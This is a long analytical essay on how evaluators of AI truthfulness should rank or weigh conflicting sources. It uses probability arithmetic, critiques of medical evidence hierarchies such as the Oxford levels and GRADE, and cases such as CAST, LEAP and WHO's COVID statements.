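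I think Grundmann's reply answers much of Lackey's objection to preemption, but it only partly supports a fixed tie-break. A fixed tie-break makes a grader ignore both her own hunches about cardiology and the opinions of other cardiologists. Grundmann's reply supports ignoring the hunches, but the other cardiologists' opinions are the kind of evidence that Grundmann says a layperson may still use against an expert.

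The tie-break also applies where Grundmann's conditions fail. For example, the surveyors who measured Mount Ostrel in 1931 can't have taken last year's satellite measurement into account, so using both measurements wouldn't count the satellite one twice.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes a rule between preemption and constant weighing for people deciding whether to believe an AI system. Under this rule, they should defer by default, but hold back or reconsider if the claim lies outside the system's tested domain, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence the system probably didn't consider. The same four exceptions would make sense for an evaluator deferring to a survey office. A fixed tie-break allows none of them unless the evaluator writes them into the ranking beforehand.

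### The practical case for a fixed order

Even if weighing the evidence is better in principle, one practical reason to avoid it is that the results may be harder to repeat. Two laboratories that use the same ranking and the same documents should produce nearly the same answer key. Graders with more discretion can differ a great deal. Valjakka and colleagues' judges did so over a single instruction, and choosing between sources leaves at least as much room for interpretation.

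A fixed order also takes less work. Once the evaluator finds an answer in the top source, they don't need to read the other sources, estimate how reliable they are, or find out which ones copied from others. For a test with thousands of claims, this could save weeks of expert time.

A fixed ranking also limits an evaluator's discretion after seeing the results. A company that grades its own model might be tempted to prefer whichever source agrees with the model on a disputed question. If it publishes its ranking before running the test, outsiders can check whether it followed the ranking. The evaluator still uses discretion when writing the ranking, and one poor choice near the top can affect hundreds of answers.

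Finally, a ranking protects the answer key against repetition. Anyone can publish the same false claim on twenty websites, and a careless method that counts websites will rate it as well supported. A language model weighing the sources might make the same mistake. Under the fixed tie-break, twenty websites ranked below the survey have no effect on any claim the survey covers. Claims outside the survey don't get this protection. If only one blog discusses an obscure claim, and blogs are on the list, the answer key follows the blog. An attacker also gains more from corrupting the top source than under any other method, because no lower source can correct the error.

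### The arithmetic of weighing sources

We can calculate how much accuracy a fixed order loses on a yes-or-no question, such as whether Mount Ostrel is more than 2,920 metres high. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks the two answers equally likely, and a source gives the right answer with probability *p*, whichever answer is right. Its answer then multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, and one that is right 75% of the time multiplies them by 3.

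If the sources make their errors independently, the evaluator can multiply these numbers together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each source a weight:

*w* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The evaluator adds up the weights on each side and chooses the heavier side. *Ranking of weighted majority rules* credits Nitzan and Paroush, who began publishing on the subject in 1982, with proving that the best rule always has this form when the accuracies are known. These rules range from a simple majority vote, where all the weights are equal, to the "expert rule", which gives every source except the most accurate a weight of zero. The fixed tie-break is the expert rule, provided the top-ranked source is the most accurate.

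Deferring to the top source is the best choice only if its weight is at least as large as all the other weights put together. If its weight is smaller, deferring to it will be wrong more often than not when all the other sources oppose it.

With only two sources, the better one always has the larger weight. Raz's argument is therefore right about a person comparing her own judgment with one better authority, if each has a steady rate of error and she has nothing else to go on. *Are two better than one* shows that, with three sources, a majority vote beats the best source exactly when any two weights add up to more than the third. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and two others are right 75% of the time. The two weaker sources together multiply the odds by 3 × 3 = 9, the same as the better source alone, so following the best source and taking a majority vote are both right 90% of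 the time.

Adding one more source breaks the tie. Suppose the survey is right 90% of the time, while an encyclopedia, a newspaper and a climbing guide are each right 75% of the time, all independently. If all three oppose the survey, the odds are 27 to 9 that it is wrong, so it has a 25% chance of being right. If at least one agrees with the survey, the odds are at least 27 to 9 in its favour. Proper weighting therefore departs from the survey only when all three oppose it, which happens on about 5.6% of claims.

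An evaluator who always follows A gets 90% of the answers right. One who weighs all four is right in two situations:

- A is right and at least one of the others is too: 0.9 × (1 − 0.25³) ≈ 0.886
- A is wrong and the other three are all right: 0.1 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.042

These add up to 92.8%. The gain of 2.8 percentage points is modest, and an evaluator might reasonably give it up for a cheaper and more repeatable test. But the average includes claims on which all four sources agree, which need no tie-break. When the sources disagree, A is right 84% of the time and proper weighting 89%. In a test of mostly disputed claims, an answer key based on A would have more errors than A's overall record suggests.

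The most important assumption here is that the sources are independent. Suppose the newspaper and the climbing guide both copy the encyclopedia. Their three answers then count as one, and multiply the odds by 3 instead of 27. A is right 75% of the time even when all three disagree with it, so following A is the best policy. If an evaluator overlooks the copying, the three matching answers outvote A on every disagreement, and the answer key is right only 75% of the time. This mistake is realistic because many newspapers print the same agency report.

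Planted claims work the same way. Three fabricated pages are enough to overturn A if the evaluator credits each with 75% accuracy, but it takes six if the evaluator credits each with only 60%.

Following A is much riskier if A gets worse and nobody notices. Suppose its accuracy falls to 60%, perhaps because the survey office has lost its funding and stopped updating its figures. An evaluator who always follows A would then be right 60% of the time. One who noticed the decline and changed the weights would be right 84.4% of the time, the same as a majority vote of B, C and D, because A's new weight would be too small to change any result. Even one who didn't notice and kept the old weights would be right 75.9% of the time, because the other sources would correct some of A's errors.

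The table compares the three policies. "Original weights" means the evaluator still treats A as 90% accurate and the others as independent and 75% accurate.

| Situation | Always follow A | Original weights | Correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent sources | 90% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Same sources, only claims on which they disagree | 84.1% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| B, C and D copy one another | 90% | 75% | 90% |
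| A falls to 60% accuracy | 60% | 75.9% | 84.4% |

Correct weights never do worse than following A, but evaluators seldom know the correct weights. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, call the assumption that everyone's accuracy is known very restrictive and often far from true. An evaluator could estimate accuracies from claims that have since been settled, as Goldman suggests for experts, but the estimates will be rough if there are few such claims. A ranking requires only the order of the sources, but the order isn't enough to tell whether a *strict* ranking is safe. In this example, A would still be the best source if it were right 90% of the time, but it would have to be right more than 96.4% of the time (odds of 27 to 1) before the evaluator could ignore the other three without losing accuracy.

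Weighing also gives graders more chances to make mistakes. Suppose that when graders weigh the sources, carelessness flips their verdict at random on some share of the claims. If that share is above about 3.3%, weighing loses its advantage in the four-source example, and following A does better. I suspect many grading teams would exceed 3.3%, though they could reduce the risk by having a simple program add up the weights.

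### Take-the-best

Psychologists have studied a rule very like the fixed tie-break. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein introduced take-the-best in 1996 as a model of how people make quick judgments with little information. It is a rule for deciding which of two things is greater in some respect, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It goes through a list of clues, such as whether a city is the national capital or has a team in the top football league. It stops at the first clue that distinguishes the two cities and ignores the rest.

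Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with several methods that combine all the clues, including multiple regression, which weights each clue based on the data. Take-the-best was about as accurate as regression on the German cities, although it usually used only a few clues. Ignoring information does little harm under at least three conditions.

One condition is that the weights fall steeply. If four clues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the later clues can never outweigh an earlier one, because 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, and 4 is more than 2 + 1. Going down the list then gives the same answer as adding up the weights. This is the condition for the expert rule, applied at every rank. The weights in the four-source example, in the ratio 2:1:1:1, fail it at the first rank because 2 is less than 1 + 1 + 1.

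Another is that the clues overlap. If cities with a top football team nearly always have a university too, checking for the university tells you little more. This is like the case where B, C and D copy one another.

The third is a shortage of data. Regression has to estimate a weight for each clue, and with few examples it may fit accidents in the sample that don't recur in new cases. Take-the-best only has to estimate an order, which is easier to get approximately right. An evaluator who has checked each source on only a dozen settled claims might therefore do better with a rough order than with precise-looking weights.

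Unlike most source hierarchies, though, take-the-best gets its order from the data. A clue ranks high if it has usually pointed to the right answer when it distinguished the two options. A hierarchy that puts agencies above newspapers because agencies are more official hasn't been tested this way. The success of take-the-best is therefore a good argument for ranking sources by their measured accuracy on the kind of claim in question, but it gives little support to ranking them by prestige.

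A strict ranking makes most sense when the top source is almost always right and the sources below it mostly repeat information from elsewhere. Drug approval is a good example, since newspapers get that information from the regulator's own register, though someone should still check from time to time that the register is up to date. Whether the drug works is a harder case, because several research groups may have tested it separately and the regulator may have last looked at the evidence years ago. If three good independent trials contradict the regulator's assessment, the evaluator will probably get a better answer by taking them into account.

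## What do philosophers of science object to in evidence hierarchies?

The case for deferring to one source depended on how often each source is right. Medicine's evidence hierarchies instead rank types of study by how well their design protects against error, so a doctor can rank a new study without knowing the track record of the people who ran it. Philosophers of science have criticised these hierarchies since the early 2000s, and many of their objections also apply to rankings of other sources.

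### The Oxford levels

A typical hierarchy is CEBM's *Levels of Evidence 1*, which researchers at the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford began in 1998 and updated in 2009. For questions about whether a treatment works or does harm, it has ten levels:

| Level | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| 1a | Systematic review of randomised trials with consistent results |
| 1b | Single randomised trial with a precise result |
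| 1c | "All or none" |
| 2a | Systematic review of cohort studies with consistent results |
| 2b | Single cohort study, or a low-quality randomised trial |
| 2c | "Outcomes" research, and studies that compare whole populations |
| 3a | Systematic review of case-control studies with consistent results |
| 3b | Single case-control study |
| 4 | Case series, and poor cohort or case-control studies |
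| 5 | Expert opinion without explicit critical appraisal, or based on physiology, laboratory research or first principles |

A case-control study starts with people who have a disease and people who don't, and compares what happened to them earlier. A case series describes treated patients without a comparison group. "All or none" covers dramatic changes, where either every patient used to die and some now survive, or some used to die and none die now.

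Evidence hierarchies rank studies by how free they are from systematic error, also called internal validity. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy has a systematic error, and weighing yourself a hundred times won't remove it. Likewise, a study of vitamin users can include a million people and still mislead if vitamin users were healthier to begin with.

Stegenga (2013), in *Down with the Hierarchies*, mainly attacks a "categorical" reading of evidence hierarchies, which holds that a study from a higher level is necessarily more reliable than one from a lower level, other things being equal. He finds this reading in a textbook that advises doctors to stop reading any study that wasn't randomised and go on to the next.

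The Oxford list is a little more flexible than that. A randomised trial that loses track of more than a fifth of its patients drops to level 2b, while "all or none" evidence counts as level 1 without randomisation. Users can also add a minus sign to a result that is too imprecise or inconsistent to settle the question. That result then supports only a grade D recommendation, the same as expert opinion, even if it comes from a review of trials.

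### What "higher" means

People who argue about hierarchies often don't say what they take the order to mean. Jerkert (2021), in *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*, distinguishes four possibilities. If randomised trials rank above observational studies, that could mean:

- every trial gives stronger evidence than every observational study
- a trial gives stronger evidence than an observational study that is alike in all other respects
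- a trial typically gives stronger evidence than an observational study
- the best achievable trial gives stronger evidence than the best achievable observational study

A fixed tie-break needs a stronger version of the first meaning, in which one trial outweighs any number of observational studies combined. Jerkert thinks even the weaker version is untenable for a team with months to assess the evidence, because studies of both kinds vary so much in quality. He allows that it may be adequate for a doctor with only a few minutes to decide.

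The all-else-equal reading is hard to apply, though it looks like a reasonable fallback. Few pairs of studies differ only in randomisation, because trials usually have strict rules about who can take part and observational studies usually don't. It is even harder to say what it would mean for a trial and an argument from physiology to be alike in all other respects.

Jerkert finds the last two meanings more plausible. The philosopher Jeremy Howick, who has written the most sustained defence of hierarchies that Stegenga knows of, seems to hold something like the last one. He and Alexander Mebius argued that well-conducted trials are better than well-conducted observational studies, and that it is reasonable to side with the trial when the two conflict.

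But neither meaning is enough to decide which of two particular studies to believe. Men are typically taller than women, but that is no reason to say Ben is taller than Anna once we have measured them both. If a trial and an observational study have different flaws, someone still has to examine those flaws to judge which study is more believable.

### Ideal trials and actual trials

The best argument for ranking trials highly is close to a proof. Stegenga takes it from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Let *C* be a treatment and *E* an effect such as recovery, and suppose that the treated and untreated groups are alike in every other cause of recovery. If

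P(*E* | *C*) > P(*E* | not *C*),

then recovery is more likely with the treatment than without it, and nothing else can explain the difference. On a theory that defines causes by how they change probabilities, it follows that the treatment causes recovery.

The argument works only if the two groups are alike, which random assignment is supposed to ensure. John Worrall, another philosopher, argued in 2002 that it can't guarantee this. A single random draw will probably roughly balance some of the other causes, but nobody knows which ones. The philosopher Christopher Blunt, whose doctoral thesis is the subject of Science News' *Philosophical critique exposes flaws in medical evidence hierarchies*, adds that if there are many such causes, the chance of balancing them all is low. For example, if 20 unrelated causes each have a 5% chance of ending up noticeably uneven, the chance that at least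 one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

This refutes the claim that randomisation guarantees equal groups, but it is a weaker objection to trials than it might seem. Causes that happen to favour one group partly cancel those that favour the other. Statisticians allow for the remaining chance differences in the margin of error, which shrinks as the trial gets larger. When patients or doctors choose the treatment, the groups can differ in ways that don't shrink with size. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a series on GRADE, gives this as the reason for starting non-randomised studies at a lower rating. The groups can still differ in these ways after researchers adjust for the differences they know about.

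Stegenga raises the more serious objection that a trial can go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with randomisation. The argument for trials is about ideal trials, but doctors have to rely on actual ones. His example is RECORD, a randomised trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. In the early 2000s, smaller trials suggested that the drug causes heart disease and death, and its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, started RECORD to provide evidence that the drug was safe.

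The main outcome in RECORD counted every hospital stay or death from a cardiovascular cause. Many of these probably had nothing to do with the drug, and including them made the relative difference between the groups look smaller. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 people take a drug and 1,000 don't, and the drug raises heart attacks from 20 to 30, an increase of 50%. If the researchers also count 130 other heart-related hospital stays in each group, the totals become 150 and 160, an increase of about 7%.

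Hospital stays also depend on local customs and costs, so running the trial in dozens of countries made the results more variable. The entry rules produced a group that was 99% white and unusually healthy, with a heart attack rate about 40% of that among comparable people outside the trial.

RECORD was therefore a poor test of whether rosiglitazone was dangerous, though none of this proves that the drug was. The Oxford list gives readers little help in noticing the trial's weakness. It ranks a precise randomised trial at 1b, above any review of cohort studies, unless someone judges the trial to be of low quality, and its only example of low quality is losing track of patients.

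Poor trials are common, too. Stegenga cites a review of 107 trials of one intervention, in which 85% left it unclear whether the staff enrolling patients could see which treatment the next patient would get. Staff who know this may steer sicker patients into one group. In another sample, of 127 trials, only 15% reported how the researchers had randomised. These figures partly reflect bad reporting, since researchers may have randomised properly without describing how.

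Systematic reviews rank above single trials, but selective publication and reporting can bias them. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 antidepressant trials registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A systematic review based on the journal articles could have been ranked at level 1a, even though it would have found 48 of 51 trials apparently positive when the FDA had judged only 38 of 74 positive.

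Stegenga admits that bad trials don't by themselves refute a relative ranking, because every observational study might be even worse. But he considers this extremely implausible, and points out that the first evidence that smoking causes lung cancer came from large observational studies.

### Different questions need different rankings

A trial mainly supports the claim that a treatment works for the people in the trial. Following Cartwright, Stegenga separates this claim from the claims that the treatment will work for us and that it causes harm. Even if trials are the best evidence for the first claim, they may not be the best evidence for the other two.

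To conclude that a treatment that worked in a trial will also work for us, we need reasons to think that our situation resembles the trial in the ways that matter. Our patients may be older than those in the trial or have other illnesses. Introducing the treatment widely can also change the conditions that made it work, which Cartwright thinks is a particular danger with social policies.

GRADE has a procedure for part of this problem. In the next article of the series, Guyatt (2025) tells raters to compare the patients, treatments and outcomes in a study with the ones they care about, and to consider lowering the rating if the differences are substantial. This prevents overconfidence, but raters still have to find the missing evidence elsewhere.

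Trials can miss harms partly because many harms are rare. If a drug seriously injures one person in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about an 82% chance of seeing no injuries. Researchers also tend to choose patients and outcomes that make benefits easier to detect, which often makes harms harder to detect. According to Stegenga, most serious harms are discovered only after a drug is approved, through observational analysis of doctors' reports.

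Studies that would normally rank near the bottom of a hierarchy can be excellent evidence of harm. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 had bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel. The study had no comparison group, but one was hardly necessary because these injuries almost never happen spontaneously in any given month.

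Jerkert thinks the contrast between benefits and harms is slightly off. Survival is a benefit and death is a harm, but a researcher who counts one has also counted the other, so the same studies must be good evidence for both. He argues that the right ranking depends on whether the researchers specified the outcome in advance. Harms usually call for a different ranking because nobody knew to look for them.

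The Oxford centre has since changed its list. The 2009 version put treatment and harm in the same column. *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Howick, Chalmers and colleagues, 2011) arranges the table by question and, according to CEBM, treats common and rare harms separately. This answers much of the objection about harms. It also means the centre no longer offers one ranking for every claim about a treatment.

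In *Two Dogmas of Evidence Hierarchies*, Blunt rejects the broader assumption that decisions based on strongly supported information are the most likely to be good. Trials mostly measure average effects. Suppose one painkiller lowers everyone's pain by 10 points, while another lowers it by 20 points in half of patients and does nothing for the rest. Both lower pain by 10 points on average, so even perfect trials would not distinguish them by that average. A patient choosing between them would want to know about this difference and about any sign of which half she is in.

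If nobody knows which patients respond to a drug, the average effect is still the best available guide. Blunt's objection therefore matters most when the ranking leads people to neglect evidence about how responses vary, whether that evidence already exists or could be collected.

### Combining evidence that conflicts

A list of levels ranks evidence without showing how much stronger one level is than another. It places 1b above 2b, for example, but doesn't show whether three studies at 2b should outweigh one at 1b. Setting the log-odds weights in the previous section requires this information.

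Stegenga prefers quality assessment tools, which are checklists or scoring systems that cover many features of a study. One by Cho and Bero has 24 questions on topics such as blinding and statistical analysis, and others cover up to 35 features. A ranking always has less information than the scores it is derived from, because nobody can recover the scores from it.

But more information helps only if people can use it consistently, and Stegenga accepts that these tools have problems of their own. Guyatt and colleagues report that raters often disagree when they use RoB 2, a sophisticated tool for finding bias in trials. Review teams also set different thresholds for counting a trial as high-risk. One team required a single failed item, another two out of seven, and a third three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues doubt that anyone will establish the right threshold.

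A more basic complaint is that hierarchies don't explain how to combine studies that disagree. Stegenga writes that in practice people ignore the lower levels and use only the trials. Jerkert agrees that knowing the order of the levels is little help here, whichever of his four meanings is correct.

Blunt also objects to the assumption that people can judge each piece of evidence in isolation. Several case-control studies, for example, found that people who drank more coffee were more likely to get pancreatic cancer, and a risk that rises with the dose usually suggests a real cause. Guyatt and colleagues explain that the actual cause was smoking. Smokers drank more coffee, and heavier smokers drank the most. Readers needed evidence about smoking, as well as the coffee studies, to see this.

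Howick proposes weighing together all evidence of sufficiently high quality, because doctors are rightly confident in some treatments that nobody has tested in trials. Stegenga objects that Howick doesn't explain how to weigh this evidence or why medium-quality evidence should count for nothing. He adds that the dispute is about which evidence is high quality in the first place.

Stegenga has also argued that there may be no satisfactory way to combine rankings from different kinds of evidence. He adapted a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no voting rule based only on voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The trouble comes from cases like the one below, which Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, uses in his reply. Three kinds of evidence each support three rival hypotheses to different degrees:

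| | Hypothesis *x* | Hypothesis *y* | Hypothesis *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second kind | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Third kind | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

If we look only at the order within each row, two kinds of evidence favour *x* over *y*, two favour *y* over *z*, and two favour *z* over *x*, so the majority ranking is circular. If we use the numbers and trust each kind equally, *y* wins easily. If the first two kinds turn out to be unreliable and deserve only a tenth the weight of the third, *z* wins with 1.03, against about 0.2 for each of the others.

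The circle appears only because the method ignores the strength and reliability of the evidence. Ignoring strength can be defended in an election, where a fanatic's vote shouldn't count for more than a moderate's, but Lehtinen sees no reason to ignore it when weighing evidence. Stegenga objected that this assumes we can compare different kinds of evidence, which he had denied. Lehtinen answers that anyone who decides which kinds to include has already begun comparing them.

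Lehtinen's reply to the theorem is convincing, but it doesn't support the fixed tie-break, which avoids the circle by letting the top source decide alone. Arrow's conditions exclude that as dictatorship. Lehtinen usually advises avoiding mechanical formulas and looking more closely at the evidence and how people produced it.

### Is GRADE still a hierarchy?

GRADE is the main test of whether a hierarchy can survive these objections. In GRADE, a study's design sets only the starting rating, which is high for trials and low for non-randomised studies. The other possible ratings are moderate and very low. Raters assess each outcome separately, because the same study can be reliable about deaths but unreliable about pain.

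To rate a body of evidence down for bias, they first classify each study as having a low or high risk of bias. They then follow a rule that depends on how much each group contributes:

1. If high-risk studies dominate, for instance with more than 65% of the statistical weight, raters usually combine all the studies and lower the rating.
2. If there is a fair amount of low-risk evidence and it gives clearly different results, they use only the low-risk studies and keep the rating.
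3. If the low-risk and high-risk studies agree, they use all of them and keep the rating.

A review of steroids for pneumonia is an example of the second case. Hospital stays were about 1 day shorter with steroids in the low-risk trials and 4.4 days shorter in the high-risk trials. The reviewers based their conclusion on the low-risk trials alone.

Under GRADE, raters consider moving well-conducted non-randomised evidence up one level if the treatment more than doubles or more than halves the risk (a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5), and two levels if the relative risk is above 5 or below 0.2. Unnoticed differences between groups are unlikely to produce effects that large. For example, observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. That justifies moving the evidence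 from low to moderate certainty.

Stegenga argues that a system like this has abandoned hierarchy. In evidence-based medicine, he says, a hierarchy was supposed to be the basis for ranking studies, and it used one property or very few. Once raters consider several properties, the hierarchy no longer determines the ranking. He concludes that they might as well drop it and use a scoring tool that can give each property the weight it deserves.

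Stegenga is right that study design no longer settles the result, but it still matters. Suppose ten careful cohort studies agree that a drug cuts deaths by 20%, a relative risk of 0.8. That effect is too small to raise the GRADE rating, so unless larger doses bring larger benefits, the evidence keeps its starting rating of low. A body of trials with one serious fault would be rated moderate. For effects of ordinary size, then, the starting point often decides which evidence ranks higher. Stegenga makes much the same point earlier in his paper, where he complains that GRADE is still fundamentally categorical, and this makes it difficult for him to maintain both criticisms at full strength.

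GRADE's guidance is similarly mixed. *GRADE guidance 24 optimizing the integration of randomized and non-randomized studies* (Cuello-Garcia, Santesso and colleagues, 2022) tells reviewers not to rely on classic evidence hierarchies when choosing which non-randomised studies to include. But it also suggests not screening such studies if trials provide high-certainty evidence on the important outcomes. This resembles a fixed tie-break, except that reviewers must first check how certain the trial evidence is.

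The different starting points are not essential to GRADE either. According to GRADEpro's *GRADEing outcomes step-by-step*, non-randomised studies don't have to start with a low rating if raters use ROBINS-I, a tool for judging how far a study falls short of an imaginary ideal trial of the same treatment. Cuello-Garcia and colleagues had not yet found a non-randomised study with little enough bias for reviewers to combine it with trials without major concerns. If that is typical, the low starting point is mostly a shortcut to a rating that careful raters would reach anyway.

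Blunt (2015), in *Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine*, accepts that GRADE survives earlier philosophical criticism, but objects that it leaves out how treatment effects vary between patients. He also discusses the more modest defence that a hierarchy is just a rule of thumb. CEBM defends its 2011 levels this way, arguing that simple rules are often as accurate as complicated ones. As with take-the-best, this defence depends on testing the rule, and Blunt finds little evidence that using hierarchies improves patients' care.

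### From ranking studies to ranking institutions

Stegenga's distinction between ideal types and actual studies applies equally to institutions. A national survey office may be more accurate than encyclopedias in general, but an evaluator checking the height of Mount Ostrel has to assess the office's specific figure from 1931, which could be outdated despite the office's standing.

Institutions should also be ranked differently for different questions. In the antidepressant example, the regulator's files gave a much better picture of the trials than the medical journals did. For a rare side effect that appeared after approval, a hospital's records might be better than either. An evaluator who uses one list for every medical claim repeats the problem that the Oxford centre tried to fix in 2011.

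The objection about combining evidence is weaker for some institutions. A single trial's result doesn't reflect other trials, but an agency can read all of them before it publishes advice. If the agency has weighed the trials well, counting them again alongside its advice is the mistake that Grundmann warns against. The objection still applies to evidence that the agency never saw or handled badly.

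Blunt's point about decisions matters less here, because truthfulness evaluations usually test whether a statement is true, not what a patient should do. It matters more when a chatbot gives personal advice, such as "this drug will help you", because an agency's statement about the average patient can't establish that the drug will help that user.

Worrall's objection doesn't apply to rankings of institutions, because nobody ranks institutions by whether they randomise. But the main argument for ranking trials highly doesn't apply either, since being an official body doesn't remove a source of error the way random assignment does. The remaining grounds for ranking an institution are its record and how it reaches its conclusions.

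The founders of evidence-based medicine distrusted official standing. Blunt's *The Authority of Evidence-Based Medicine* describes the early movement as a revolt against senior doctors, in which any junior colleague could challenge them to produce a trial. David Sackett, one of the movement's leaders, believed that experts inevitably harm their own fields. By 1999 he was an authority himself, and Blunt recounts that he announced his retirement that year because he thought he had too much influence.

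Medicine's hierarchies therefore don't support trusting an agency simply because it is an agency. The Oxford list puts expert opinion at level 5 only if it lacks explicit critical appraisal or rests on theory and laboratory work. An agency that publishes a careful review of the trials has done much more than state an opinion. An evaluator could likewise rank an agency's statement highly only when the agency shows the evidence behind it. Other fields can easily lose such conditions when they borrow medicine's hierarchies. Blunt (2020), in *5 years*, observes that education, criminal justice and social work tend to adopt the simplest hierarchies rather than systems like GRADE.

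## When have highly ranked sources been overturned?

An evaluator who puts official bodies at the top of a source hierarchy needs to know how often those bodies are wrong and what kind of evidence exposes their mistakes. Medicine has well-documented cases, but they don't all support the same conclusion. If a randomised trial overturns official advice, that is a reason to rank sources by type of study rather than by institution. If observational or laboratory evidence was right and a higher-ranked source was wrong, that counts against ranking by type of study, by institution, or both.

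### Trials that overturned practice and advice

Some people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors often gave them drugs to suppress the extra beats, as Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. Because the beats predict death, doctors expected the drugs to prevent deaths, but nobody had shown that they did. A pilot study of 500 patients was too small to detect an effect on deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry.

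CAST began enrolling patients in June 1987. The researchers first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989 it had done so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. They then randomly assigned those 1,727, in whom the drugs seemed to work, to an active drug or a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking either drug, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

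An evaluator who ranked kinds of study would have handled this case well, because the Oxford list puts a precise randomised trial far above an argument from physiology. CAST overturned a common practice, but it is less clear that it proved any official statement wrong. Doctors were using the drugs widely, but the researchers described the effect on sudden death as unknown, and a careful agency might have done the same.

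In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for US children's doctors, recommended that infants at high risk of allergy eat no peanuts until the age of three. British guidance from 1998 had also told parents to keep allergenic foods from such infants. A table in *What are the beliefs of pediatricians and dietitians regarding complementary food introduction* lists the AAP's advice on delaying these foods with the comment "no evidence presented". In 2008 the AAP replaced that advice with *Effects of early nutritional interventions on the development of atopic disease*, which found little evidence that delaying solid foods beyond four to six months prevents allergic disease. It also found too little data to show that any dietary measure after that age protects children.

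Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*, tested the question directly in a trial known as LEAP. They enrolled 640 infants aged between 4 and 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. They pricked each infant's skin with peanut extract and divided the infants into those with no reaction and those with a small one. Within each group, they randomly assigned infants either to avoid peanuts or to eat at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week, usually in a peanut-and-maize snack, until the age of five. They then fed nearly all the children peanut under supervision to see who was allergic:

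| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five, avoided peanuts | Allergic at five, assigned to eat peanuts |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction (530 children) | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Small reaction (98 children) | 35.3% | 10.6% |

Parents knew which group their child was in, but this knowledge is very unlikely to explain such large differences in a supervised feeding test. The trial didn't include infants with stronger skin reactions or those at ordinary risk.

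If an evaluation always sided with the AAP when sources conflicted, the LEAP trial would not have changed its verdict until the AAP changed its advice. Interim guidance followed in August 2015, only six months after the trial was published, and in 2017 the AAP endorsed national guidelines recommending that most infants be introduced to peanut early. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2025) reports that peanut allergy in children up to three later fell by 27.2%, although comparing rates before and after the guidance can't rule out other causes.

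Hormone therapy for menopause was more widespread than either of these practices. In the 1990s more than one in four US women took oestrogen, alone or with a progestin, on the assumption that it would also reduce heart disease and dementia, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). The Women's Health Initiative compared hormones with placebo in randomised trials of more than 26,000 women. Its first findings, in 2002, linked hormone pills to higher rates of stroke, blood clots and breast cancer. Prescriptions fell steeply, and in 2003 the FDA put a boxed warning, its most serious kind, on the labels.

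*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) counts this as a reversal. It cites Manson and colleagues' 2013 overview of the trials, which found a complicated mix of risks and benefits and advised against using hormones to prevent chronic disease. That conclusion leaves open whether a woman with severe hot flushes should take hormones.

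In all three cases, a ranking of studies would have put the trial above whatever people had relied on before, but the ranking would have helped only once the trial existed. In 1986, an evaluator looking for the highest-ranked evidence on the heart drugs would have found no adequate trial.

### Lower-ranked evidence that was right first

The early observational evidence on smoking and lung cancer, which Stegenga cites, doesn't refute a fixed rule for choosing between kinds of study when they conflict, though it is a standard example against evidence hierarchies. No trial has randomly assigned people to decades of smoking, so the rule moves down the list and accepts the observational studies. It goes wrong only if the evaluator treats the absence of trials as evidence that smoking is safe, or ranks some doubtful official or expert opinion above the studies.

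The spread of COVID-19 is a harder case. At a press conference on 11 February 2020, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) called the new coronavirus airborne. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, an analysis of infection-control experts' behaviour in the pandemic, recounts that he soon apologised for using "the military word" and explained that he had meant droplets. On 28 March, WHO tweeted that COVID-19 was not airborne. The version it sent to the press, *Coronavirus* (2020), labels the claim that COVID-19 is airborne "INCORRECT" and asks readers to help stop misinformation. In it, WHO said that the droplets are too heavy to hang in the air and that people can breathe in the virus within a metre of an infected person.

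WHO was more cautious in a technical brief for hospitals, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19*, where it wrote that airborne spread may be possible during procedures such as putting a patient on a ventilator. An evaluator that ranked WHO first would therefore have had to choose between WHO's flat denial and its qualified one.

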